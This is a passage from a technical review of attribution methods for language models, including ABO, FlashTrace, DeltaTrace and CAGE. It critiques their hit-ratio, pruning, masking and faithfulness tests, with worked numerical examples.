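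A bias of $\alpha$ multiplies a token's weight by $e^{\alpha}$, and the softmax function then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. For example, a bias of 1 raises a weight of 0.10 to 0.27 / (0.90 + 0.27), or about 0.23.

Their method, attention bias optimization (ABO), gives each of the $L$ prompt tokens its own bias $\alpha_i$, which is the same in every layer and attention head. It then adjusts the biases step by step to reduce the loss

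$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = -\log p_{\text{bias}}(y \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{L} \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

Here $p_{\text{bias}}$ is the probability of the answer $y$ when the model runs with the biases. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns each bias into a number between 0 and 1. The first term rewards biases that make the answer more likely, and the second penalises high biases, so only tokens that raise the answer's probability should keep high biases. The sizes of the final biases are the attribution scores.

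If the biases raise the probability of "Yin" from 0.90 to 0.99, the first term falls by about 0.095. Raising one token's bias from 0 to 1 increases its sigmoid from 0.50 to 0.73, which adds 0.023 to the loss if $\lambda$ is 0.1. The improvement therefore outweighs the penalty for raising four tokens' biases by 1, but not five. If $\lambda$ is 1, it doesn't outweigh the penalty for even one. Zhang and colleagues used values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1, so this choice could change the scores substantially.

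The loss also has no minimum, so there is no best set of biases to find. Attention weights depend only on the differences between biases, so lowering every bias by the same amount reduces the penalty without changing the model's output. The scores therefore depend partly on where the optimisation starts and stops. In practice, it starts from random values and runs for at most 50 to 200 steps. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that results vary between runs, and they report averages over three runs without error bars.

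ABO had by far the highest hit ratios. On LLaMA-2-7B, it got 41.8 percent at 1,000 tokens, about twice AT2's ratio, and 18.8 percent at 4,000 tokens, about three times AT2's. On Mistral 7B, it got 15.4 percent at 10,000 tokens. Its lead was similar when the password had several tokens. On LLaMA-2-7B at 1,000 tokens, ABO then got 38.3 percent and AT2 got 15.4 percent.

### What the model used and what it could have used

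Zhang and colleagues argue that if more attention to a token makes the answer more likely, the token must be important for that answer. This shows what the token can do when the model attends to it more than usual, but not whether it had this effect in the original run, which is what a faithful explanation should describe.

In their own experiment with three passwords, the model could use the second sentence, since adding a bias was enough to make it answer "Vin", but it answered "Yin" without the bias.

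The same problem can arise when explaining the answer the model actually gave. Suppose a text gives the correct password twice, and the model takes it from the first copy. More attention to the second copy might also make "Yin" more likely, so ABO could give that copy a high score even though the model didn't use it.

ABO could also miss a token that the model uses. If a token already has an attention weight of 0.98, a bias of 1 raises the weight only to about 0.99. Because a higher bias gains so little, the token may get a low score even though the model relies heavily on it. Plain gradients fail for a similar reason where the output has levelled off.

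Adding the original attention to the bias might help with this, but Zhang and colleagues decided against it because the original weights partly reflect a token's position. Their concern is reasonable, given how poorly raw attention performs in other tests, but those weights are the only part of the calculation that describes how the model behaved without interference.

The password test can't show how often these problems occur, because only one sentence contains the password and the model had no other sentence to get it from. A better test would include two copies of the password. Researchers could block attention to each copy in turn to find out which one the model relied on, then check whether ABO gave that copy the higher score.

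### Longer prompts lower every hit ratio

Even uniform scores have a lower hit ratio in a longer prompt, because the same 75 tokens make up a smaller share of it. A method's hit ratio can therefore fall without the method becoming worse at telling relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. Dividing each method's hit ratio by that of uniform scores corrects for this. A result of 1 means that relevant tokens score no higher than average.

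| Method | LLaMA-2-7B, 1,000 tokens | LLaMA-2-7B, 4,000 tokens | Mistral 7B, 1,000 tokens | Mistral 7B, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Input times gradient | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| TDD | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 6.1 |
| TokenSHAP | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| AtMan | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| AT2 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| ABO | 5.6 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 21.4 |

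On Mistral 7B, every method did better relative to uniform scores at 10,000 tokens than at 1,000. The results for LLaMA-2-7B are mixed, but 4,000 tokens is close to this model's context limit. At 3,000 tokens, AT2 was at 4.9 and AtMan at 5.1, so the sharp drop after that may be due more to that limit than to the saliency methods.

These ratios aren't perfectly comparable across lengths either, because a perfect method would get about 14 at 1,000 tokens and 139 at 10,000. A measure without this ceiling is $r$, the average score of a relevant token divided by the average score of an irrelevant one. With $k$ relevant tokens in a prompt of $n$ tokens,

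$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{rk}{rk + (n-k)}$$

For Mistral 7B, $k$ is 72. AT2's hit ratio was 20.4 percent at 1,000 tokens, so $r$ was 3.3. At 10,000 tokens the hit ratio was 5.6 percent, so $r$ was 8.2. If $r$ had stayed at 3.3, the hit ratio would have fallen to 2.3 percent. By this measure, AT2 separated the relevant tokens from the rest more clearly in the longer prompt.

The low hit ratio still matters to anyone who wants to know what share of the influence came from the secret, because 94 percent of the attribution mass is on the wrong tokens. But many people use a saliency map to find the few most important tokens, and for them the order of the scores matters more.

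A method can rank every relevant token above every irrelevant one and still have a hit ratio of only 5.6 percent. This would happen if each of the 72 relevant tokens scored 8.2 and each of the other 9,928 scored 1. Squaring all the scores would leave the order unchanged and raise the hit ratio to 33 percent, more than twice ABO's result. Real scores are less regular, so squaring AT2's scores might not help as much. But ABO, unlike the other methods, includes a penalty meant to concentrate its scores on few tokens, so some of its lead could come from concentration instead of a better ranking. Reporting how many of the 72 highest-scored tokens were relevant would have settled this.

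### What counts as a hit

The hit ratio counts any score on the system prompt or the question as correct. A rule that put all its score on the final colon would get 100 percent without finding the password. A method that favours the beginning and end of the prompt would also do well.

Such preferences are common. *FocuSFT* (2026) describes how language models give more attention to tokens at the beginning and end of a text, regardless of their relevance. Attribution scores can follow a similar pattern. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) scored the words in 80-word texts for their effect on the next word, and the highest scores were mostly on the last five words, with a smaller group at the very beginning. In the password test, those positions belong to the question and the system prompt, so high scores there would all count as hits. A separate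 hit ratio for the secret would show whether a method had found it, but Zhang and colleagues report only the combined figure.

The hit ratio may also be wrong to count every high score on unrelated text as an error. Positions after the secret can take in information from it, as "Answer:" and commas seem to do in few-shot prompts. If the model stores the password at the next full stop and later retrieves it from there, a method based on attention should give that full stop a high score, but the hit ratio would count it as an error. This can't explain high scores on text before the secret, where the password isn't yet available.

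The rest of the text may also have some influence. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) found that accuracy in an artificial long-text task fell sharply as the number of distractors grew. Unrelated text might therefore make "Yin" less likely even when the model still gives that answer. If so, a faithful method should give some of that text negative scores.

How the researchers treated negative scores could change the results considerably. Suppose the relevant tokens' scores total 0.5, while the unrelated tokens' positive scores total 0.4 and their negative scores total −0.4. Adding the scores with their signs gives a total of 0.5 and a hit ratio of 100 percent. Ignoring the minus signs gives a total of 1.3 and a hit ratio of 38 percent. Input times gradient and TDD both produce negative scores, and Zhang and colleagues don't specify which calculation they used.

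### Keeping only the highest-scored tokens

Zhang and colleagues also ran a pruning test that avoids several of these problems because it depends only on the order of the scores. The test uses LongBench, a collection of tasks with long texts, and takes its questions about Wikipedia articles. They removed the lowest-scored tokens and measured how often the model still answered correctly. They didn't include TokenSHAP in this test.

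The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-14B.

| Method | 50% removed | 90% removed | 95% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform scores | 45.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| TDD | 77.3% | 39.1% | 9.1% |
| Input times gradient | 79.3% | 41.2% | 9.8% |
| Gradient norm | 79.6% | 41.0% | 10.1% |
| AtMan | 80.9% | 54.1% | 34.1% |
| AT2 | 81.2% | 56.0% | 36.2% |
| ABO | 81.7% | 65.1% | 51.2% |

TDD had a higher hit ratio than both gradient methods in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt length. Its lead was large in some cases, such as Mistral 7B at 3,000 tokens, where TDD got 9.2 percent and neither gradient method got more than 3.3 percent. That advantage didn't carry over to the pruning test, where TDD did worse than both methods on all three models whenever the researchers removed at least half of the tokens. These differences are less than 3 percentage points and have no error bars, so they don't establish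 that TDD is worse at pruning.

One possible reason is that TDD's forward variant tends to score words near the end of the prompt higher. This helps the hit ratio, since the question is at the end, but it doesn't help find facts in the middle of an article. Zhang and colleagues don't specify which variant they tested. The two tests also used different models, which may have contributed to the change of order.

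Uniform scores are a weak baseline in this test because they don't rank the tokens, so pruning with them is presumably random and damages the question as well as the articles. Zhang and colleagues describe the task as multiple-choice, where guessing should sometimes succeed, so an accuracy of zero suggests that the pruned prompt no longer made the task clear. A stronger baseline would keep the whole question and remove random tokens from the articles. That would show how much of each method's accuracy comes from finding the right facts and how much from keeping the question readable.

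ABO's 15-point lead over AT2 with 95 percent of the tokens removed is the best evidence for its scores, because having concentrated scores gives it no advantage in this test. But pruning tests whether the remaining tokens are enough to produce the answer, which is close to what ABO searches for. If an article states a fact twice and the model used the first statement, keeping only the second would work just as well. High accuracy after pruning therefore doesn't show that ABO found the tokens the model used.

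Zhang and colleagues suggest that pruning with ABO could make models run faster. For a single question, it would be slower, because ABO first needs an answer to explain and then takes up to 200 optimisation steps on the full prompt.

ABO also did best in two tests that Feng and colleagues had used for TDD. Blanking out the highest-scored tokens in prompts that lead to toxic text lowered the toxicity of Mistral 7B's output from 0.53 to 0.24 with ABO, 0.28 with AT2 and 0.36 with TDD. Replacing one token with "negative" raised the share of negative continuations from 54 percent to 90 percent with ABO, 80 percent with TokenSHAP and 69 percent with AT2. Neither test included a comparison with randomly chosen tokens, and changing random tokens had produced most of the effect in Feng and colleagues' experiments. The methods can still be compared with each other, and their order changed again, since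 TokenSHAP did better than AT2 in the second test but worse on the hit ratio.

### Raising attention to a misread word

The final experiment changes the model's attention to correct its mistakes. In one GSM8K mathematics question, 20 percent of a dance class of 20 students take contemporary dance, 25 percent of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. A small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, calculated 25 percent of all 20 students instead of the remaining 16 and answered that 55 percent take hip-hop. When Zhang and colleagues added a positive attention bias to the word "remaining", the model gave the correct answer of 60 percent.

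They then collected 50 GSM8K problems that the model had answered incorrectly because it misread them. For each problem, they selected the misread words by hand and raised the model's attention to them, leaving the text unchanged. The model then answered 45 of the 50 correctly. Zhang and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the errors came from too little attention to those words rather than a lack of ability.

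However, the researchers report no control with other words. In the dance problem, the obvious control is to add the same bias to "students" or "class". If that also corrected the answer, the effect would not be specific to "remaining". They also don't report what happens when the model tries again without the bias. They selected these 50 problems because the model had failed on them, but it might not fail every time. If it normally solved such problems half the time, it would get about 25 right on a second attempt. Getting 45 right would still be a clear improvement, but a much smaller one than going from 0 to 45.

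Even with those controls, a correction wouldn't prove that the model had overlooked the word. Someone who knows the right answer chose which word to emphasise, so the bias also acts as a hint. Underlining "remaining" might help a student who had noticed the word but misunderstood what it referred to. Measuring the model's attention to the word before adding the bias would help distinguish these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues don't report that measurement. Since they chose the words by hand, the experiment tests the effect of attention biases, not whether ABO can find the misread word.

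*ChainSearch* (2026) includes a control of the kind missing here. It tests whether changing the outputs of selected attention heads improves a model's reasoning, and compares the results with those from changing randomly selected heads on the same 256 problems. It also counts the correct answers that became wrong. One version of the change corrected 3 answers and spoiled 7. Zhang and colleagues tested only problems that the model had got wrong, so their experiment couldn't show whether correct answers would be spoiled.

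*Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) also provides evidence that directing attention can help. Its system did better on every benchmark with attention steering during reasoning than without it. The system automatically chooses the words to steer attention toward, because choosing them by hand isn't practical for large experiments.

The examples that Zhang and colleagues print also raise doubts about the count of 45. Besides the dance class, they show five corrections, and only one of these, about the price of groceries, is free of problems:

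- A question about an employee's salary has the answer 9,360 dollars, according to the answer key reproduced in *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation* (2025). With more attention to "month", the model stopped mistaking a monthly salary for a yearly one, but its "correct" answer was 10,541.52 dollars.
- A question about doorbell rings has the answer 175, according to *GLOBE* (2026). The paper prints 605 as the answer both before and after the correction.
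- A question about video games says that a boy lost five games "right after" a comparison, and the paper counts a change from 40 to 55 as a correction. In *SMART* (2024) and *Look Before You Leap* (2024), the same question says "right before", which makes 40 correct.
- A question about jelly beans says that a quarter of the beans in a jar are coconut flavoured and that there are 750 of these. The total is then 3,000, which was the model's original answer, but the paper counts 4,000 as correct. That would be right if three quarters of all the beans were red and a quarter of the red ones were coconut flavoured.

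Some of these may be copying errors in the paper that didn't affect the experiment. The salary question is harder to explain that way, because the bias apparently corrected the misreading but the final answer was still wrong. If the researchers counted such cases as successes, fewer than 45 of the answers were correct.

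## Tracing an answer back to the prompt through a long chain of reasoning

In the password test, the model could copy its answer straight from the prompt, but reasoning models often write thousands of tokens first and then draw mostly on that text for their answer. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured how this affects attribution scores and developed FlashTrace, which follows influence back through the reasoning to the prompt. FlashTrace is very fast on long responses, but how much better it is than older methods depends heavily on the test.

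### Reasoning tokens absorb the scores

Pan and colleagues began with a variable-tracking task from RULER, a collection of tests on long texts. The prompt contains a chain of assignments, such as "X1 = 48213", "X2 = X1" and "X3 = X2", hidden in unrelated text, and the model has to trace the value through the chain. Qwen-3 8B solved the task once by answering directly and once after writing out its reasoning.

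The researchers scored the text before the answer with AttnLRP, which passes scores backwards through the network. The reasoning's share of the attribution mass rose from about 80 to over 90 percent as the reasoning got longer. They also measured the recovery rate, the share of relevant prompt tokens that rank among the top 10 percent of prompt tokens. It was 26 percent when the model answered directly and below 10 percent when it reasoned first. A random ranking would recover 10 percent on average, so by this measure the scores were no better than chance when the model reasoned first.

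The recovery figures come from a single example, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. It's also unclear which method produced them, because Pan and colleagues name AttnLRP in the main text but describe a masking method in an appendix. The general pattern is plausible, though, and Wu and colleagues had already found that chain-of-thought lowers the scores of the question's words in small models.

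High scores on the reasoning correctly reflect its direct influence on the answer. Suppose the reasoning ends with "So X1, X2 and X3 all equal 48213" and the answer is "X1, X2, X3". The model can copy the answer from that sentence, so the sentence is the main direct influence. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, and AttnLRP treats it like a word the user typed. Any score that reaches the embedding of "X3" in the reasoning stops there. The method can't trace it back to what led the model to write "X3", because the model generated that token at an earlier step.

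But the user asked which parts of the prompt led to the answer. Someone checking a wrong answer would learn only that the model had repeated its own conclusion.

A common response is to discard the scores on generated text and keep those on the prompt. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, which uses AttnLRP to study prompts that ask a model to write optimisation algorithms. They found that example code and the instructions about it had the strongest influence on the new code. Their scores leave out any influence an example had on later lines of code by shaping earlier ones.

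Discarding the scores of tokens outside the prompt and rescaling the rest gives the prompt 100 percent of the attribution mass, but it doesn't change how the prompt tokens rank against each other. If the answer's few direct links to the prompt go mostly to the words of the question, the question will still rank above the assignments. A method that follows indirect influence is useful only if it changes this ranking.

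### Two ways of passing scores backwards

AttnLRP adapts an older technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the logit of one answer token and divides this number, the relevance, among the values that produced it in the layer below. It then divides each of those shares again, layer by layer, until it reaches the embeddings. In a simple linear layer, each input gets a share in proportion to what it contributed. For example, if two inputs add 3 and 2 to a value of 5, and that value has a relevance of 10, the inputs get 6 and 4. The total stays the same at every layer:

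$$\sum_i R_i^{\ell} = \sum_j R_j^{\ell+1}$$

Here $R_i^{\ell}$ is the relevance of value $i$ in layer $\ell$. Attention is harder because it multiplies weights by vectors, and both depend on the input. AttnLRP has special rules for the softmax and for these products that also preserve the total relevance. According to *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), AttnLRP needs a separate backward pass for every answer token, so the computation grows with the length of the response.

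Information flow routes (IFR), by Ferrando and Voita, use no gradients. In each layer, a position's new vector is the sum of its old one and what attention and the feed-forward step add. IFR scores each contribution $\mathbf{z}$ by how much closer it brings the sum to the final vector $\mathbf{y}$:

$$\text{proximity}(\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{y}) = \max\big(0,\; \lVert \mathbf{y} \rVert_1 - \lVert \mathbf{y} - \mathbf{z} \rVert_1\big)$$

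Suppose $\mathbf{y}$ is (4, −2), the sum of the contributions (3, 0), (2, −3) and (−1, 1). The L1 norm of $\mathbf{y}$ is 6. Removing the first contribution leaves (1, −2), with a norm of 3, so its proximity is 3. Removing the second leaves (2, 1), so its proximity is also 3. Removing the third leaves (5, −3), with a norm of 8, so its proximity is 0. After rescaling, the shares are ½, ½ and 0. The third contribution worked against the result, but IFR gives it 0 because it has no negative scores.

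Pan and colleagues point out that proximity measures how much of one vector ends up in another, not causal effect, so they check the scores by masking tokens.

### FlashTrace step by step

FlashTrace builds on IFR. It first runs the model once over the prompt, reasoning and answer, and saves the hidden states and attention weights.

IFR would then process each answer token separately and average the results. FlashTrace instead adds the vectors of all the answer tokens together and treats the sum as a single target. This is cheap because of how attention works. The contribution of position $j$ to answer token $i$ is an attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ times a vector $\mathbf{v}_j$, and $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the same for every answer token. Its contribution to the whole answer $S$ is therefore

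$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{i,j}\,\mathbf{v}_j = \mathbf{v}_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{i,j}$$

If three answer tokens give a prompt token weights of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, FlashTrace adds them to get 0.35, multiplies the vector once by that sum, and computes one proximity instead of three. For a 5,000-token answer, it computes one instead of 5,000. A longer answer still means more weights to add, but each weight is a single number, while each vector contains thousands.

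The shortcut can lose information. Suppose a prompt token contributes (2, 0) to one answer token, whose vector is (4, 0), and (−2, 0) to another, whose vector is (−4, 0). Each proximity is 2 when computed separately, but the contributions sum to zero and so do the answer vectors, so FlashTrace gives the prompt token a score of zero. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that vectors could cancel like this but saw no sign that it harmed their results.

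The first hop scores every earlier token by its share of the influence on the answer. The second hop traces the reasoning itself. FlashTrace adds up the vectors of the reasoning tokens, this time weighting each by its first-hop score, and computes what contributed to that sum. Reasoning that had little influence on the answer gets little weight, so the prompt words that contributed to it get little credit for it.

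Finally, FlashTrace combines the two sets of prompt scores. Suppose the first hop puts 0.1 of the attribution mass on the prompt and 0.9 on the reasoning, and the second hop traces 0.6 of the reasoning's share to the prompt. The prompt's total is then

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.64$$

The other 0.36 remains on the reasoning, which partly depends on earlier reasoning. A third hop with the same proportions would move another 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.216 to the prompt. In general, with $\mathbf{w}^{(k)}$ as the prompt scores from hop $k$, counting from zero, and $\rho_k$ as the share that hop leaves on the reasoning,

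$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{final}} = \mathbf{w}^{(0)} + \rho_0\,\mathbf{w}^{(1)} + \rho_0\rho_1\,\mathbf{w}^{(2)} + \dots$$

The second hop can also change the ranking of the prompt tokens. Suppose the question scores 0.05 in each hop, while an assignment scores 0.02 in the first and 0.30 in the second. The question ranks higher after the first hop, but the final scores are 0.095 for the question and 0.29 for the assignment.

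### Large gains and small ones

Pan and colleagues tested the methods on responses from Qwen-3 8B, mostly with 100 correctly answered examples per task. Besides recovery, they used two measures based on masking. RISE masks prompt tokens in 20 steps, starting with the highest-scored, and averages how much of the original response's score remains, so lower is better. MAS adds a penalty when the remaining share of the response's score differs from the remaining share of attribution mass.

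The table includes two datasets of questions that require combining several facts, HotpotQA and MoreHopQA, as well as competition problems from MATH. The variable-tracking figures are averages over four versions of the task.

| Test | Masking | AttnLRP | IFR | FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable tracking: recovery | 4% | 20% | 19% | 66% |
| Variable tracking: RISE | 0.416 | 0.335 | 0.135 | 0.127 |
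| HotpotQA: RISE | 0.133 | 0.155 | 0.074 | 0.033 |
| MoreHopQA: RISE | 0.249 | 0.286 | 0.146 | 0.128 |
| MATH: RISE | 0.380 | 0.368 | 0.354 | 0.348 |
| MATH: MAS | 0.520 | 0.524 | 0.490 | 0.446 |

FlashTrace recovered more than three times as many relevant tokens as IFR in variable tracking, but its RISE score was only slightly better. On MATH, their RISE scores differed by 0.006, reported without error bars. With 100 problems, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

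The large gain in recovery may come from how Pan and colleagues set up the test. In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the methods on the same published examples but ranked only the tokens in the passage, leaving out the rest of the prompt. IFR then recovered 79.4 percent of the relevant tokens, AttnLRP 79.0 and FlashTrace 76.6. They also let longer chains use the top 20 or 30 percent of tokens, but this can't be the main reason for the change, because IFR rose from 14 to 81 percent on the shortest chains, where the cut-off was still 10 percent. IFR and AttnLRP may have found the assignments in the original test but ranked the question or the instructions above them. If so, ignoring those words would have been enough to fix the problem, without tracing back through the reasoning.

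Pan and colleagues' own results also give reason to doubt that the second hop helps. On MoreHopQA, RISE was 0.127 without it, 0.128 with it and 0.133 after two further hops. MAS improved only from 0.209 to 0.205. These numbers don't support their description of the improvement from recursion as significant. FlashTrace already had its advantage over IFR on this task after the first hop, so the advantage must come from treating the answer as one span.

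Pan and colleagues also tested a slower version of the same idea, which uses IFR to trace influence through every reasoning token separately. It did better, lowering RISE on MoreHopQA from IFR's 0.146 to 0.116. So following the reasoning seems to help, but FlashTrace's shortcut loses part of the benefit. The slower version took 11.2 seconds per example, compared with 0.72 for FlashTrace.

FlashTrace's advantage on code is large but hard to interpret. On 133 Python exercises, it had a RISE of 0.013 (lower is better), while IFR had 0.710. RISE would be about 0.5 if the response's score fell at a steady rate as tokens were removed, so IFR did very badly. But FlashTrace explained the whole program, while Pan and colleagues describe the IFR versions as explaining only the final line. Explaining a line like "return result" reveals little about why the model wrote the rest of the program.

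The other tests have a milder form of this problem. RISE and MAS measure the probability of the whole response, including the reasoning, whereas the older methods explained only the final answer.

FlashTrace's clearest advantage is speed. For a response of 5,000 tokens, it took under 20 seconds, while IFR, the fastest of the older methods, took over 38 minutes. The prompt in this test had only 100 tokens, which suits FlashTrace because it saves time mainly on long responses. On HotpotQA prompts of 4,096 tokens, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds and IFR took 12.7. AttnLRP took only 2.6 seconds, but its RISE score was far worse.

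### Explaining the whole response at once

Liang and colleagues avoid the second hop by explaining the whole response, including the reasoning. Their method, DeltaTrace, runs the model on the original prompt and on a version in which an end-of-text marker replaces every prompt token to be scored. Both runs use the same stored response. DeltaTrace then divides the difference in the response's log probability among the prompt tokens, so each token gets credit for its effect on the reasoning as well as on the answer. The scores can be negative, and they add up to the total difference.

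To do this, it replaces each gradient with the slope between the two runs. If a value inside the network rises from 1 to 3 and the next step's output rises from 2 to 8, the slope is 6 / 2 = 3.

DeltaTrace did better than FlashTrace on MATH, with a RISE of 0.232 compared with 0.349 on the same examples. It was also ahead on 10 of the 13 tasks. But RISE masks tokens with the same end-of-text marker that DeltaTrace uses and measures the probability of the same response, so DeltaTrace is dividing among the tokens very nearly the quantity that the test measures. The same was true of JoPA and AT2 in their tests.

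Its target could also give a high score to a prompt sentence that caused a long digression in the reasoning, even if the digression had no effect on the final answer. FlashTrace should give that sentence a low score, because it weights each part of the reasoning by its influence on the answer.

### CAGE: a graph of sentences

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduces CAGE, another way to follow influence through the reasoning. CAGE can use any attribution method to score how much each earlier sentence influenced each sentence the model wrote. It then sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1. These scores form a graph with arrows from earlier sentences to later ones.

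To find a prompt sentence's influence on the answer, CAGE multiplies the numbers along each path between them and adds up the paths. Suppose a prompt has two sentences, and the model writes one sentence of reasoning before its answer. The reasoning takes 0.8 of its influence from the first prompt sentence and 0.2 from the second. The answer takes 0.7 from the reasoning, 0.3 from the second prompt sentence and nothing directly from the first. The totals are

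$$\text{first: } 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56 \qquad \text{second: } 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.44$$

Discarding the score on the reasoning would have left the first sentence with nothing. For a graph of any size, a matrix $A$ holds the direct influences, and the sum over all paths is

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The series ends after finitely many terms, because influence only moves forward in the text.

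Walker and Ewetz applied CAGE to five attribution methods and compared each with its ordinary version, which ignores influence between generated sentences. They used Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three tasks: MoreHopQA, simple mathematics and listing facts from the prompt. In the main comparison for mathematics, CAGE had better RISE and MAS scores in all 40 tests, with an average improvement of 16 percent. It also scored better in every test in two further sets of 40 on the other tasks, with average improvements of 11 percent.

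These 120 tests aren't independent, since they reuse the same questions and RISE is part of MAS. Some of the improvements are tiny, such as a RISE of 0.184 instead of 0.185. But the improvement is consistent across five quite different methods, and the two versions of each method differ only in whether they follow the reasoning. This makes it better evidence that following the reasoning helps than FlashTrace's own hop comparison.

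Another test checked whether the scores covered all the relevant sentences in a mathematics problem. Walker and Ewetz inserted copies of "Unrelated sentence." into each problem and counted how many of the original sentences received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. CAGE scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons. With masking on Llama 3 8B, for example, it raised coverage from 26 to 44 percent. The test assumes that the model uses every original sentence about equally, so it partly tests plausibility.

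Nobody has compared CAGE directly with FlashTrace. Both papers report RISE for Qwen-3 8B on MoreHopQA, but ordinary masking gets 0.305 in one and 0.249 in the other, so the set-ups clearly differ. The methods suit different uses. CAGE covers paths of any length and works with masking, so it doesn't need access to the model's internals. But masking takes roughly one run per sentence, and a long chain of reasoning can have hundreds. FlashTrace scores single tokens, normally stops after the second hop, and needs the hidden states and attention weights.

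A third option for models that supply only probabilities is AttriCoT, which Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues describe in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. It fits a causal model to the reasoning steps, and the number of runs it needs grows in proportion to the number of steps.

### Can influence be multiplied along the chain?

FlashTrace and CAGE both assume that influence multiplies along the chain of reasoning. If a reasoning sentence supplies 0.6 of the answer and a prompt sentence supplies half of that reasoning sentence, the prompt sentence is credited with 0.3 of the answer. This estimate can be wrong when the answer uses only part of the reasoning sentence.

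Suppose a prompt says that Anna is 12 and has 5 apples, and asks how many she will have after getting 3 more. The model writes "Anna, who is 12, starts with 5 apples" and then answers "8". The prompt's statements about her age and her apples might each account for half of the reasoning sentence. If that sentence accounts for 0.6 of the influence on the answer, multiplying the two shares gives the statement about her age a score of 0.3, even though changing her age to 13 would leave the answer at 8.

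Working with tokens should reduce this error. FlashTrace can give "5" a high weight in the second hop and "12" a low one. But the hidden state over "apples" may contain information from both numbers, and the method can't identify which part of that vector the answer depends on.

Multiplying shares also loses whether an effect is positive or negative. A prompt sentence might support the answer by stopping the model from pursuing a wrong idea that would have led to a different one, but neither method counts this as support. Walker and Ewetz tried keeping negative scores, but the totals became unstable because signs flip and scores can grow very large as they pass along the chain. They present the graph as a simplified model of how influence spreads, not as a description of the network's computation.

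The masking tests can't show whether multiplication is justified, because they keep the original reasoning. If the test masks "5 apples" in the prompt, the model still sees "starts with 5 apples" in the reasoning before it answers, so "8" stays likely. Masking mainly lowers the probability of the reasoning itself. Testing whether the number of apples determined the answer would require changing 5 to 6 and letting the model write new reasoning. This is slow for a chain of thousands of tokens, but a saliency map could narrow down which edits to try.

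### Filler words that push towards the answer

A chain is harder to follow when the words that carry the influence seem to have no relevant content. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Challenging the Explanation Based on Preceding Tokens*, studied such words in short continuations. In their main example, the prompt is "A student listened to Einstein's lecture, and", and the model continues with "he learned the theory of relativity". They replaced "he learned the theory of" with a paraphrase, "he studied the principle of", and measured how this changed the log odds of "relativity", $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

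With LLaMA 2 7B, the paraphrase made the original answer less likely in every example, and the log odds fell by more than 1 in 82 percent of them. With a small DeepSeek reasoning model, the log odds fell by more than 1 in 53 percent of examples and rose slightly in 12 percent.

They then removed the evidence from the prompt by changing "Einstein's" to "Lily's". For LLaMA, the original wording still raised the log odds by 2.24 on average compared with the paraphrase, making the odds about nine times as high. For the DeepSeek model, the original wording raised them in 59 percent of examples and lowered them slightly in the rest.

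The reported percentages are all multiples of one seventeenth, which suggests that each model had only 17 examples. Many of the results also have a simple explanation. "The theory of relativity" is a set phrase, so "the theory of" makes "relativity" more likely regardless of who gave the lecture. The researchers suggest that the model may choose such words intentionally to help it reach the answer, but their experiments give no evidence of intention. They also acknowledge that these short continuations aren't strict chain-of-thought reasoning.

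Even so, the result matters for tracing, because a reader of a saliency map would probably dismiss a high score on "the theory of" as noise when those words did help produce the answer. A second hop would then look for what made the model write them. If it was "Einstein's", the trace leads to the right word. But it could instead be "lecture", since people often learn theories in lectures, and then much of the credit would go to a word unrelated to relativity.

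The model may also have chosen "theory" over "principle" partly at random. In that case, no word in the prompt explains the choice, although the choice affects what comes next. CAGE still makes the prompt's scores add up to 1, so it attributes the effect of a random choice to the prompt. Running the same prompt many times would show the effect of chance, because the prompt can't cause differences between the runs.

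## How the choice of test changes the verdict on faithfulness

Most of the rankings so far come from tests that remove the tokens a method scored highest, or keep only those tokens, and measure how the output changes. Whoever runs such a test must choose what to put in place of the missing tokens, how many to remove, and what score to expect from an uninformative explanation. Recent experiments that vary these choices show that they can change which method ranks first.

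### Comparing explanations with random words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, give the example of a film review, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model classifies as positive. An explanation picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". The probability of "positive" is 0.78 for the full review and 0.50 for an empty one. Deleting everything except the two chosen words gives 0.72, so they retain most of the review's effect:

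$$\frac{0.72 - 0.50}{0.78 - 0.50} = 0.79$$

Replacing the missing words with words from other reviews turns the text into "gorgeous a seductive an" and lowers the probability to 0.61. The share retained is then 0.39, although the model and the explanation are the same and only the perturbation operator, the way the test removes words, has changed.

ICE compares these numbers with how much random words retain. It repeats the test with 50 random word sets of the same size and counts how many the explanation beats. In the example, it beats 92 percent of them under deletion and 68 percent under replacement. Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation faithful if this win rate is above 60 percent, and worse than random if it is below 50. Their table labels the 68 percent result "weakly faithful", but it counts as faithful by their own threshold. The explanation therefore passes under both operators,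 even though the retained share halves under replacement. Random words also retain less under replacement, so comparing against them removes part of the difference between operators.

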